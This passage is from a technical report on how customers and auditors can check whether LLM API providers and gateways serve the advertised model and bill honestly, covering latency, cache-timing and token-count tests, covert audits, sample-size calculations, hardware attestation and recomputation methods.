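Here $\mu_T$ is the average response time and $\sigma_T$ is its standard deviation. If a gateway alternates between a fast model and a slow one, the coefficient should rise. It will also rise if the gateway is busy or the network is unreliable, so Lin and colleagues treat it only as supporting evidence. They measured response times from one location and included time spent retrying failed requests.

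The study's latency figures have a more serious problem. On mathematics questions, the minimum, median, 90th-percentile, 99th-percentile and maximum latencies for GPT-4o at `b*ie` are all about 2.24 times the official ones. Multiplying all latencies by the same number leaves the coefficient of variation unchanged, yet the study reports 1.10 for `b*ie` and 0.63 for the official service. Other gateways show similar fixed ratios. The paper does not explain this, so its latency results are poor evidence against any gateway. The study's materials are public, so others can repeat the measurements.

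### Prices and bills

To check a bill, Lin and colleagues calculate what a request should have cost:

$C_{expected} = (n_{in} - n_{cached})\,p_{in} + n_{cached}\,p_{cached} + n_{out}\,p_{out}$

The $n$ terms are the numbers of input, cached and output tokens, and the $p$ terms are the gateway's published prices for each. If the gateway offers no discount for cached tokens, $n_{cached}$ is zero.

For GPT-4o, `o*ey` charged 11.09, which is 62.8 percent more than the 6.81 it should have charged according to its own price list and token counts. `z*ng` charged 10.14, exactly what the same calculation gives. The official service cost 2.27 for a similar amount of text, so `z*ng` was very expensive if the amounts are in the same currency (the study gives no currency), but its customers could see the price before they bought. Customers of `o*ey` could not have predicted their bill from the published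 price, whether the gateway overcharged them deliberately or had failed to update its price list.

The identity test would not have revealed the overcharging by `o*ey`. The classifiers attributed more than 90 percent of its answers to the advertised model for both GPT-4o and GPT-5. `b*ie` had the worst identity results but billed GPT-4o correctly. Lin and colleagues also list smaller overcharges for other models, including 9.9, 15.0 and 15.5 percent.

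The study attributes its token counts to the 25-turn conversation, in which each request repeats everything said so far. Input should therefore far exceed output, but the official service recorded 139,025 input tokens and 201,060 output tokens. This casts doubt on the description of the workload, but not on the difference between what `o*ey` charged and what its own figures implied.

The auditor also has to check the token counts, because a total can be calculated correctly from a wrong count. `o*ub` reported 365,097 output tokens, 82 percent more than the official service, and charged the right price for that number. The formula can't show whether the answers were that long.

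### Detecting the cache from response times

A provider could overcharge by failing to report cached tokens, which are much cheaper than ordinary input. Customers can sometimes detect caching because a model starts answering sooner when the provider has already processed the beginning of the prompt and stored the result.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, turned this into a statistical test. They generated prompts of 5,000 random letters, so that nobody else was likely to have sent the same text. To produce a cached request, they sent a prompt up to 25 times, then sent another that shared only its first 95 percent. For an uncached request, they sent a new prompt. They asked for only one output token, so the response time was the time to the first token.

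After collecting 250 times of each type, they compared the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

$D = \max_t \left[F_{cached}(t) - F_{new}(t)\right]$

$F(t)$ is the share of responses that arrived within $t$ seconds. If 90 percent of the supposedly cached requests and 20 percent of the new ones finished within 0.4 seconds, $D$ would be at least 0.7. Gu and colleagues reported caching only when the p-value was below one in 100 million, with stricter limits when they ran several tests. A full test used about 34 million input tokens and cost between $1.69 and $8.44 on the chat models they audited.

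In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight of 17 providers. They repeated the test with one account sending the first prompts and a different account sending the last. At seven providers, including OpenAI for one of its models, a customer's request ran faster because an unrelated customer had sent similar text. In principle, someone could use this to learn whether another customer had sent a particular prompt, although the team could not extract unknown prompts. At least five providers made changes after the team reported its findings to them.

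This is a partial exception to the rule that customers can't test promises about data. It can show that a provider kept something derived from a prompt long enough to speed up another request, but not that the provider stored the text itself or used it for training.

A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. The test found no difference in speed for DeepSeek, even though DeepSeek disclosed its caching and reported cached tokens in its responses. Timing also cannot reliably determine the correct charge for a single request, because the times of cached and uncached requests overlap. Over many requests, however, an auditor could identify a provider that speeds up repeated prompts, advertises a discount for them and reports no cached tokens.

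### Counting visible tokens

A buyer who can see the whole answer still can't be sure how many tokens the model produced, because the same text can be divided into tokens in different ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Damascus". If a model produces it as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but the provider reports four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", the customer pays twice as much for the same word.

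Requiring providers to publish token probabilities would make this riskier, because many false divisions would be very unlikely under the model. The team proved that finding the longest believable division is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. But a provider can overcharge without finding the longest one. In the team's experiments, a provider using a simple method could overcharge by up to 11.2 percent while reporting only believable divisions, under settings that allowed very unusual tokens. Stricter settings reduced the figure to 1.8 or 0.28 percent.

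They propose charging by the character instead. A provider that now charges $20 per million tokens, with an average of four characters per token, could charge $5 per million characters. "Damascus" would then cost the same however the provider divided it into tokens. They show that if a bill is the sum of separate token prices, only prices based on characters remove the provider's incentive to misreport how it divided the text. Providers' costs would still depend on tokens, so they would earn less on text that needs many tokens per character.

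Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, developed a test for the existing pricing system. For each answer, the auditor uses the model's token probabilities to estimate how many tokens it would use on average to write that text. Let $E_i$ be the number the provider reports minus this estimate. The auditor starts with a score of $M_0 = 1$ and updates it after each answer:

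$M_i = M_{i-1}(1 + \lambda_i E_i)$

The weight $\lambda_i$ controls how strongly one answer affects the score. If the provider is honest, the differences average to zero and the score has no tendency to rise. The probability that the score ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so an auditor who flags the provider at that point has a false positive rate of at most 5 percent, however long the audit continues.

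If $\lambda$ is 0.05 and the provider adds exactly one token to every answer, the score grows by 5 percent each time and passes 20 after 62 answers. In the experiments, where the differences varied, the test detected the misreporting policies within about 70 answers. The auditor needs the model's probabilities, which are available for open models. For closed models, the developer would have to provide access, perhaps because a regulator required it.

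### A bill for text nobody sees

Reasoning models produce many tokens that the customer pays for but can't read. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, reproduce the usage record for one question to OpenAI's o4-mini. It lists 130 input tokens and 2,950 output tokens, of which 2,624 were hidden reasoning. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the bill would be:

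| Item | Tokens | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 130 | $0.00052 |
| Visible answer | 326 | $0.00652 |
| Hidden reasoning | 2,624 | $0.05248 |
| Total | 3,080 | $0.05952 |

The customer can verify about 12 percent of this charge. If the provider overstated the hidden tokens by 30 percent, the total would rise by 26 percent to about 7.5 cents. Over a million such requests, the customer would pay an extra $15,744 for answers that looked the same.

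*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found between 25 and 46 hidden tokens for every visible one in four OpenAI reasoning models. The paper accepts that providers have reasons to hide the text, because it is long and often confused, and competitors could use it to copy the model. But the provider then both counts the tokens and profits from a higher count.

A provider could inflate a bill by reporting a false token count or by making the model produce more reasoning than the task needs. A service that uses several agents could also split a job into unnecessary steps or have the agents exchange long messages. An accurate token count would not reveal this padding, because the model did produce the tokens.

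Sun and colleagues suggest that providers could commit cryptographically to a record of the hidden text, so that an auditor could check parts of it later. *CoIn* (2025) develops a version of this, and *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes signed receipts that link each charge to a particular call. The reliability of such schemes depends on who supplies the evidence. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a provider could defeat three recent auditing schemes because it controlled the evidence they examined.

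### Predicting the hidden count

An auditor could instead estimate how much reasoning a question should need, but the lengths of the prompt and answer alone are a poor guide. When Sun and colleagues trained a small neural network on those lengths, its predictions were within 25 percent of the true reasoning length less than a third of the time.

Wang and colleagues used small language models that read the question and answer. Their system, PALACE, first sorts the question into a subject, then applies a version of the predictor trained for that subject. During training, the predictor receives a reward of

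$R = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{y}\right)$

where $y$ is the true number of reasoning tokens and $\hat{y}$ is the prediction. A prediction of 2,000 when the truth is 2,500 earns 0.8. One version, built on a model with 1.5 billion weights, came within 33 percent of the true number for 88 percent of general questions, 64 percent of mathematics questions and about 60 percent of programming and medical questions.

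That is too imprecise to challenge a single bill. Adding up many requests helps because some errors cancel out, but the same version's totals were still off by about 5 percent on general questions and 17 percent on medical ones. A provider that overstated the amount of its medical reasoning by 10 percent could easily go undetected.

PALACE also has to learn from examples of the provider's genuine reasoning. It used public text from DeepSeek's models. For a closed model, the provider would have to release examples, and a provider that intended to inflate its bills could choose unusually long examples. PALACE is more useful for noticing a sudden rise in the amount of reasoning reported for similar questions, which the customer could ask the provider to explain.

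### Answers made longer on purpose

A provider can also increase a bill by making the visible answer longer, for example by adding a hidden instruction to explain everything in detail. The model, price and token count would all still be correct. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this, based on the observation that a second instruction to write more has much less effect than the first.

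The auditor sends each of 20 questions twice, once with a request for a longer answer and once without. If the request makes the answer grow by more than 60 percent, the question scores zero. Smaller growth scores one, and no growth scores two. The auditor adds the three highest scores and flags the service if the total is at least three. Across four open models, the false positive rate averaged below 2 percent under each of three ordinary system prompts, although it reached 7.3 percent for one model with one prompt.

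The test flagged seven of 15 commercial services that sold OpenAI models. Chen and colleagues say this does not prove deliberate padding. All four services selling the older GPT-4o mini scored zero, while seven of the ten selling GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini or GPT-5.6 Luna were flagged, six of them with the lowest score that triggers a flag. The newer models may have been flagged only because they respond less to a request for more detail. The team set its thresholds on smaller open models and did not run the 40 requests on OpenAI's own service, so the results don't show whether the genuine models would also be flagged.

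## Covert purchases and sample size

Most of the tests described so far are open to benchmark evasion, because a provider can recognise the auditor's requests. Regulators face the same problem when they check banks and insurers, and one of their remedies is mystery shopping, in which the auditor buys as an ordinary customer so that the seller can't treat the test specially. Even if the auditor's name is hidden, the seller can still recognise the test if the purchase looks unusual, much as the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised emissions tests.

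### Volkswagen's two modes

In the official US emissions test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed schedule of speeds. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles with software that detected these tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during them. In normal driving, the vehicles emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The software detected tests using the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running, according to the agency's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. A car on rollers can reach high speeds without anyone turning the wheel, which rarely happens on a road.

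Official checks missed Volkswagen's software for years. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) explains that manufacturers had to test cars after production and that the EPA tested a few dozen more each year in its own laboratory. Neither programme indicated a problem. Testing more cars in the same way would not have helped, because the software would have detected the procedure every time.

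Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by testing the cars on the road. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars, which Scientific American identifies as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. On five routes in California, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW exceeded the limit only on hilly rural roads. In laboratory tests on rollers, both Volkswagens emitted about half the limit or less. Cold engines could not explain the difference, because they were already warm when the road tests began.

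Even a road test would have missed the problem if the auditor had driven only on flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres per hour, where the Passat met the emissions limit. Over a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, the car averaged six times the limit.

The measurements also did not show why the emissions were so high. Volkswagen at first blamed a software problem and told regulators that a voluntary recall would fix it. According to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the company admitted the real cause in September 2015, 16 months after the university's report, after the EPA and CARB, its Californian counterpart, had demanded an explanation.

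An AI provider can detect a test from more signs than a car can. It could watch for the same question sent ten times, a question from a published benchmark, a request for a single output token, or an account that sends only requests like these. Most of the tests in the preceding sections have at least one of these features.

### Mystery shoppers in eight countries

EIOPA, the European Union's insurance authority, has used mystery shopping to study how companies sell investment products that include insurance. Trained shoppers visited insurers, banks, agents, brokers and post offices in eight countries between January and November 2024 (EIOPA, 2025). According to the full report, *Uncovering the IBIP Sales Process* (EIOPA, 2025), national regulators agreed on common criteria for the visits so that they could compare markets. The shoppers presented themselves as cautious people with little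 financial education who wanted to invest for 10 to 15 years, and some also asked for sustainable products. They made 568 visits, but 114 were excluded because they never reached a detailed discussion or concerned a different kind of product, which left 454.

In 74 percent of visits, sellers asked how long the shopper could hold the investment, but in only 45 percent did they ask about tolerance for risk and losses. The key information document, a mandatory summary of the product, was given to 36 percent of shoppers. This figure may understate how often sellers provide it to buyers, because the shoppers left before buying and some sellers might have handed it over later. An auditor of an AI service can avoid this ambiguity by completing the purchase.

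The headline result was that 84 percent of the products offered suited the shopper, but the criterion was lenient, since a product counted if it matched any one of five needs. Regulators judged only 29 percent of products consistent with the shopper's investment goal, a return that kept up with 2 percent inflation.

The shoppers could not record their visits, so most of the findings come from questionnaires they filled in from memory. EIOPA found that they often believed they had received detailed advice even though the written summary that should accompany it was missing. It says the results are not meant for judging whether sellers complied with the law. An auditor who buys from an AI service can save every word of the exchange. EIOPA's next exercise may also leave a better record, because it will cover insurance sold online, as Ghetu (2026) reports in *EIOPA announces a new mystery shopping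 exercise*.

### Inventing products to test a certifier

Many buyers rely on a label or listing instead of checking the product themselves. An auditor can test whoever awards the label by submitting something that should fail. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for the US Congress, did this with Energy Star, the government's label for energy-efficient products. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how investigators set up four fictitious companies, with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, and submitted 20 fictitious products.

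Energy Star certified 15 of the 20 products, rejected two and had not answered on the other three when the investigation ended. The certified products included a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator and an air cleaner whose picture on the company's website showed a space heater with a feather duster attached. Energy Star approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. Two of the fictitious companies received orders from real firms that had found them on the programme's website.

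The efficiency figures on the forms all met the programme's requirements, so an official who looked only at those figures had no reason to refuse. Energy Star usually did not check the figures against anything else, and it required independent verification for only four of the 20 products. Officials rejected a fan and a light bulb after following up with the outside testers, but for the air cleaner they accepted an emailed assurance that it met the safety standard. The fourth product was among those that got no answer.

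The investigation does not show that three-quarters of real Energy Star products were inefficient, because most genuine manufacturers may have told the truth. Officials also said they tested some products already on sale, but GAO did not examine how well that worked.

The same method could test the intermediaries in the AI market. An auditor could run a 4-bit copy of an open model, offer it to a gateway as a full-precision endpoint, and see whether the gateway lists it. To evaluate a testing company, the auditor could add an endpoint with a known fault to those the company is about to examine. Unlike in an audit of real sellers, the auditor knows the right answer and can therefore measure how often the check fails. GAO acted at a senator's request, but a private auditor would be wise to get the agreement of the gateway's management first and keep the exercise secret only from the staff who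 do the checking.

### Buying from an AI service

A covert audit of an AI service could follow these steps:

1. **Write down the rule.** Before sending anything, the auditor fixes the criterion, the number of requests, the threshold for flagging the service, and how to treat errors and refusals. Wu and colleagues cleared one reseller when they stopped counting refusals as wrong answers, so an auditor who makes that choice after seeing the results could be choosing the verdict. Leaving a dated copy of the rule with someone else prevents later changes.
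2. **Open ordinary accounts.** The auditor signs up several times through the normal process, with different payment cards, and uses the accounts for real work before and during the test. Some sellers' terms forbid testing, so the auditor should read them first.
3. **Vary the place and time.** Requests go out from several regions, on different days and at different hours. A host that is short of computing power has the strongest motive to use a cheaper model when it is busiest.
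4. **Write realistic, fresh prompts.** They should resemble what customers send, and each round needs new ones. The auditor publishes them only after the audit, if at all.
5. **Query the reference alongside.** It gets the same prompts and settings at about the same time.
6. **Keep everything.** The record of each request includes the full text in both directions, the time, the account, the model and host named in the reply, the token counts and the charge. A seller that disputes the finding can compare this with its own logs.
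7. **Go back.** A second round some weeks later can show whether a fault persists.

Some ways of keeping an audit covert conflict with the most sensitive tests, which often need odd or repeated prompts. An auditor can hide a few odd prompts among many ordinary ones, but a provider that screens each request separately may still catch them. Tests that work on ordinary text, such as the rank test, therefore have an advantage that laboratory estimates of statistical power don't show.

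### Panels of real customers

Auditors can recruit real customers instead of posing as customers themselves. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has measured home broadband this way since 2011. According to the FCC's *Technical Appendix to the Thirteenth MBA Report*, each volunteer connects a small box to the home router, and the box runs scheduled speed tests when the household isn't using the connection heavily. The report used data from 2,025 homes in September and October 2022. It excluded more than half of the boxes that returned enough data, mostly because the volunteer had a plan outside the study or the box was too old to measure the plan's full speed.

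The panel avoids a bias in the speed tests that people run for themselves. Burger, Krishnaswamy and Schulzrinne point out in *Measuring Broadband America* that people may be more likely to run these tests when their connection seems slow, and that weak home Wi-Fi can make a provider look worse than it is. Complaints about AI services have a similar bias. For example, the users who analysed or reported Claude Code's performance in spring 2026 were those who had noticed a decline.

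Providers know who the FCC's volunteers are, because the FCC asks them to confirm each volunteer's broadband plan. It does this because an earlier study found that 80 percent of broadband customers didn't know what speed they had bought. As safeguards against favouritism, providers sign a code of conduct that forbids them to enhance or degrade anyone's results, and they are not told which box belongs to which home. The FCC also argues that the volunteers are too numerous and scattered for a provider to improve their service without improving everyone's.

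That last argument would not apply to a panel of AI customers, because a provider can easily route each account's requests differently. But the panel would not need the provider's help, since each customer's request names the model and the price list is usually public. The volunteers could therefore stay anonymous.

A panel can also detect cheating that depends on who the customer is. Suppose a provider gives a cheaper model to one customer in 20, chosen at random. An auditor with one account has a 95 percent chance of finding nothing wrong, however many requests the account sends. The auditor would need 59 accounts for a 95 percent chance of including at least one affected customer. Opening that many convincing accounts is hard, and recruiting 59 customers may be easier.

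The main obstacle is confidentiality, since companies won't want to share their prompts with an auditor. The FCC's boxes send their own test data and do not inspect what the household sends. A program on each volunteer's account could avoid the problem in the same way, by sending the auditor's prompts without reading the customer's.

### How many requests to send

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* proposes an audit called IRIS that sets the number of requests before contacting the suspect service. Its questions resemble those in *One Token Is Enough* but ask for short random strings, such as a series of digits. A classifier scores how unusual each answer would be for the advertised model, and answers that score above a threshold count as "tells".

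The calculation behind the number of requests works for any test that sorts answers in this way. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of requests that the provider sends to a substitute, and $q$ the chance that a substituted answer produces a tell. Assume for now that genuine answers never do. One request then produces a tell with probability $\varepsilon q$, and the chance that $m$ independent requests produce none is

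$(1 - \varepsilon q)^m \le \exp(-\varepsilon q m)$

If the auditor accepts a chance $\delta$ of missing the substitution, it is enough to make the right-hand side no larger than $\delta$. Taking logarithms gives

$m \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon q}$

Suppose the provider substitutes answers to 5 percent of requests, 60 percent of substituted answers contain a tell, and the auditor accepts a 5 percent chance of missing the substitution. The auditor then needs to send 3.00/(0.05 × 0.6), or about 100, requests and flags the service if at least one tell appears.

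This rule produces many false alarms if honest answers sometimes produce tells. If 5 percent of them do, 100 requests to an honest service will produce at least one tell 99.4 percent of the time. To keep false alarms to 5 percent over 100 requests, no more than about one honest answer in 2,000 can produce a tell. Confirming a rate that low takes about 6,000 reference answers without a single tell, or 60 times the number of requests sent to the suspect service.

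When honest tells are more common, the auditor has to compare rates. An honest service produces tells at a rate of $p_0 = 0.05$. A service that substitutes 5 percent of its answers produces them at a rate of

$p_1 = 0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.6 = 0.0775$

For a test with a 5 percent false positive rate and 95 percent power, the usual approximation is

$m = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 1.645\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$

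where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5 percent of a normal distribution in one tail. This gives about 840 requests. An honest service would produce about 42 tells, the dishonest one about 65, and the auditor would flag any service with 53 or more.

The difference grows as the substituted share shrinks:

| Share substituted | Requests if honest answers never produce a tell | Requests if 5% of them do |
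|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 250 |
| 5% | 100 | 840 |
| 2.5% | 200 | 3,060 |
| 1% | 500 | 17,900 |

Halving the share doubles the number of requests needed in the middle column. It nearly quadruples the number in the right-hand column, because the gap between the two rates halves while the random variation stays almost the same. Even so, 840 requests with prompts of 3,000 tokens and answers of 1,000 would cost only about $27 at Claude Opus 5.5's prices. Looking for 1 percent substitution would cost about $570.

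The auditor has to choose the smallest share worth detecting, because no number of requests can show that a provider never substitutes. The auditor also has to guess $q$, which depends on the substitute the provider uses. If the substitute is closely related to the advertised model and only 20 percent of its answers produce a tell, the 100-request audit will miss the substitution 37 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

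The calculation also assumes that each request has an independent chance of reaching the substitute. A provider that runs a cheaper model for one hour in 20 substitutes 5 percent of requests overall, but an auditor who sends all 100 requests within one randomly chosen hour has a 95 percent chance of seeing only the genuine model. Sending one request in each of 100 randomly chosen hours makes the assumption hold, so varying the time keeps the calculation valid as well as helping to disguise the audit.

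IRIS has performed well where these conditions hold. Its developers mixed real answers from 17 models on OpenRouter to imitate a provider that substitutes 30 percent of its requests. With 80 requests, IRIS detected the substitution 85 percent of the time on average, with a false positive rate of 1.7 percent. That average covers 218 of the 272 model pairings and excludes the 54 in which IRIS had trouble telling the models apart, many of them closely related. In a separate analysis, the number of requests needed to distinguish mixed from honest traffic doubled each time the substituted share halved, from 8 requests at 40 percent to 64 at 5 percent, which matches the pattern in the middle column.

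The 1.7 percent figure comes from comparing each model's answers with fresh answers from the same model. When the developers compared several hosts of one open model, IRIS distinguished 14 of the 15 pairs of hosts. They attribute the differences to quantization and low-level software. An honest host with unusual software could therefore fail the test far more than 1.7 percent of the time. Requests for random digits are also easy to recognise, so disguising them as ordinary traffic matters more for IRIS than for most tests.

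### Testing 100 endpoints

An auditor who tests 100 honest endpoints at a 5 percent false positive rate should expect to flag about five of them, and has a 99.4 percent chance of flagging at least one. Publishing a list of the flagged services would falsely accuse every service on it, even though each test worked as designed. Testing a single honest endpoint every month for a year carries a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

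The simplest remedy is to retest the flagged endpoints with new requests and accuse only those that fail both times. Of the five honest endpoints flagged by chance, an average of 0.25 would fail the second test. The auditor must judge the second round on its own, because combining the two rounds would include the chance results that got the honest endpoints flagged.

Alternatively, the auditor can use a much stricter threshold from the start. The Bonferroni correction divides 5 percent by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.05 percent for each endpoint. The table compares these approaches for the example in which 5 percent of honest answers produce a tell.

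| Plan | Requests for 100 honest endpoints | Chance of any false accusation | Chance of catching a provider that substitutes 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test at 5% | 84,000 | 99.4% | 95% |
| Retest those flagged | 88,200 | 22% | 90% |
| Retest a second time | 88,400 | 1.2% | 86% |
| One test at 0.05% | 177,000 | 4.9% | 95% |

Retesting costs little because few honest endpoints need it. Each extra round gives a dishonest provider another chance to pass. The auditor can reduce that risk by sending several thousand requests in the later rounds, when only a handful of endpoints remain.

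These figures are valid only if the false alarms come from chance, not from a hidden system prompt or different software. Before accusing a provider, the auditor can check for those causes by repeating the test against a reference with a similar prompt or the same software, or by asking the provider what it is running.

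## Evidence that only the provider can supply

Outside testers struggle to detect 8-bit quantization or a substitute model that answers 1 percent of requests, and they cannot tell whether a provider has deleted a customer's prompts. Stronger evidence exists, but the provider has to agree to produce it. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 defences for AI services. Ten of them use cryptography or special hardware to protect customers from a dishonest provider, and customers cannot adopt any of these ten without the provider's help.

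### Attestation, step by step

Attestation depends on a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware seals off so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter what happens inside. A language model needs two of these, one on the main processor and one on the graphics chip (GPU) that does most of the arithmetic. Cai and colleagues describe how to build such a service, which works roughly as follows:

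1. **Hash the model file.** A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing a single weight changes the string, and nobody knows how to make a different file that produces the same one. Anyone can download gpt-oss-120b and compute its hash.
2. **Publish the software.** The host releases the source code of the program that will run the model. The program hashes the weights when it loads them and checks the result against the expected value.
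3. **Measure what loads.** As the machine starts, the protected processor hashes the core of the operating system and its startup files. One of those files then checks the contents of the disk, so an altered program would either change the measurement or fail the check.
4. **Sign the result.** The program creates an encryption key, and the processor signs a report that ties the key to the measurement. The signature traces back to the chip maker.
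5. **Check the signature.** The customer's software verifies the signature, compares the measurement with the one the published software should give, and encrypts its prompts so that only the program holding that key can read them.

The GPU produces its own signed report, but customers may not have to check it. In the system that *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes, the attested software checks the GPU and starts the model server only if the GPU passes.

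The developer of a closed model can keep the weights secret, because it needs to publish only their hash. The customer can then confirm that the model hasn't changed since last month, which a comparison with the developer's own endpoint cannot show. But a developer that quantized the model before publishing the hash would pass every check.

### What the buyer still has to trust

Attestation replaces trust in the host with trust in the chip makers. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), this means trusting the makers' signing keys, their firmware and the chips' resistance to attacks that infer secrets from timing or power use. Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the protection it declares for its H100 chip, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. That exclusion matters because the host under suspicion may own the building where the chip sits.

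The buyer also has to trust whoever inspected the published software, which can have bugs even when its developers are honest. If a host had attested the copy of vLLM that garbled Kimi K2's tool calls, every signature would have been valid and the customer would have had proof that the host was running the right weights, even though the template was broken.

A customer who connects to a gateway is not connected to the attested machine. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for carrying evidence across several intermediaries, points out that hardware attestation identifies the running code but links it to a particular API request only indirectly, unless the application adds a direct link. Without that link, the customer has to trust the gateway to check the host's report and send the request to that host.

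### What attestation costs and who offers it

In early 2025, Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one H100 with and without protection. Protection reduced throughput (total tokens produced per second) by 15.38 percent with a single request and by 2.88 percent with 64 requests at once. It increased the wait for the first token by 9 percent with one request and 16 percent with 64. *EnclaveX* (2026) found a similar pattern on the newer H200, with high overhead for small batches of short prompts that fell as the batches and prompts grew.

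*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) provides more recent figures. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and did not measure startup or attestation time. On B200 chips, a well-configured service lost 1 to 3 percent of its throughput, while standard software lost 30 to 40 percent in some configurations. Much of the difference comes from the encrypted channel between the processor and the GPU, which adds about 12 microseconds to each command. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. When the software bundled the commands into one, the step took only 4 percent longer.

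The larger obstacle is that the biggest sellers don't offer protected inference. According to *Beyond Training* (September 2026), neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock exposes it through its API, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic documents any. Google does rent out protected virtual machines with H100s, according to its documentation cited in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), so a host, or a buyer willing to run an open model, can already build an attested service on them.

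### Recomputing answers with a shared seed

A provider can offer evidence without special hardware by letting customers set the random seed and disclosing how it samples tokens. An auditor with the model's weights can then use DiFR (Karvonen et al., 2025) to predict almost every token.

Even an honest service can give different answers to the same question. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one Qwen model, asked the same question 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, gave 80 different answers. A rounding error can change one token, and the rest of the answer then diverges. DiFR avoids this problem by running the provider's answer through the auditor's trusted copy of the model instead of generating a separate answer. At each position, the copy calculates which token it would have chosen after the same preceding text, so a changed token affects the comparison at only that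 position. Processing an existing answer is also three to five times as fast as generating one.

To decide how much noise to tolerate, the auditor runs the genuine model on several kinds of GPU, records the discrepancies and sets a threshold that only 1 percent of genuine batches exceed. For Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than one genuine token in 1,000 had a discrepancy above 0.15 on any setup tried. With a 4-bit copy, one token in 100 had a discrepancy above 1.04.

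Tolerating more noise makes small faults harder to find. Runs of a larger Qwen model that met the specification varied more between GPUs, and the standard version of the test could not distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the specified 1.0, even with 10,000 tokens. It also missed a simulated bug that chose at random between the two most likely tokens 1 percent of the time. Counting only the rare, large discrepancies made the bug easy to detect.

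A provider willing to change its software can also record a fingerprint of the model's internal values as the model writes each answer. For a vector of internal values $a$, the provider sends $f = Pa$, where $P$ is a random matrix that reduces thousands of numbers to a few. The auditor computes the same quantity on a trusted copy and measures the distance between the two fingerprints. This method detected 4-bit copies of the larger Qwen model from two to four tokens, while the test on text needed about 300. Detecting 8-bit storage of the model's working memory with near-perfect accuracy took less than half a byte per token when the provider and auditor used the same kind of GPU, and up to 30 bytes per token when they used different kinds.

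However, a matching fingerprint shows only that the genuine model has processed the text. A provider could write an answer with a cheaper model and then run it through the genuine model to produce the fingerprint. This seems likely to save computing, since reading is three to five times as fast as writing according to figures from Karvonen and colleagues, although they argue that it would use as much computing as the provider hoped to save. Checking the tokens as well would rule out this substitution.

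In November 2025 the team ran the version of the check that needs no cooperation from the provider, at a temperature of zero, on five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's results were consistent with its advertised precision of close to 16 bits, and Silicon Flow's with its advertised 8 bits. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference, although an older chat template probably explains much of the gap for Cerebras and DeepInfra. A shared seed would let auditors check ordinary traffic too, but only if they have the model's weights. For a closed model, only the developer and anyone it trusts with a copy have them.

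### Checking a few requests at random

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for auditing closed models while keeping their weights secret. The method checks a random few requests, which can be enough because a provider gains little by cheating on only a handful.

The provider first publishes a hash of the full-precision model. With every answer, it also sends a hash of the raw token scores the model produced while generating it, so it cannot change those scores later. The auditor buys answers like any other customer, and reveals who they are and asks for proof only after receiving one. The provider then runs the full-precision model over the same tokens and proves how far the resulting scores are from the committed ones.

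The comparison at each step uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the committed scores imply probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent and the full-precision model gives 50, 35 and 15 percent, the distance is (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05)/2 = 0.10. For Llama 3 70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017 percent of steps when the provider ran the model honestly at 16 bits, at 1.7 percent when it used 8 bits, and at 11 percent when it substituted the 8B model.

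The method flags an answer if too many of its steps exceed a set distance. Across four models and three sets of questions, it flagged 1.3 to 10.3 percent of individual answers from 8-bit copies and 42 to 99 percent of substituted answers. Guo and colleagues extrapolated a false positive rate below one in 100,000, because none of the honest answers they tested were flagged.

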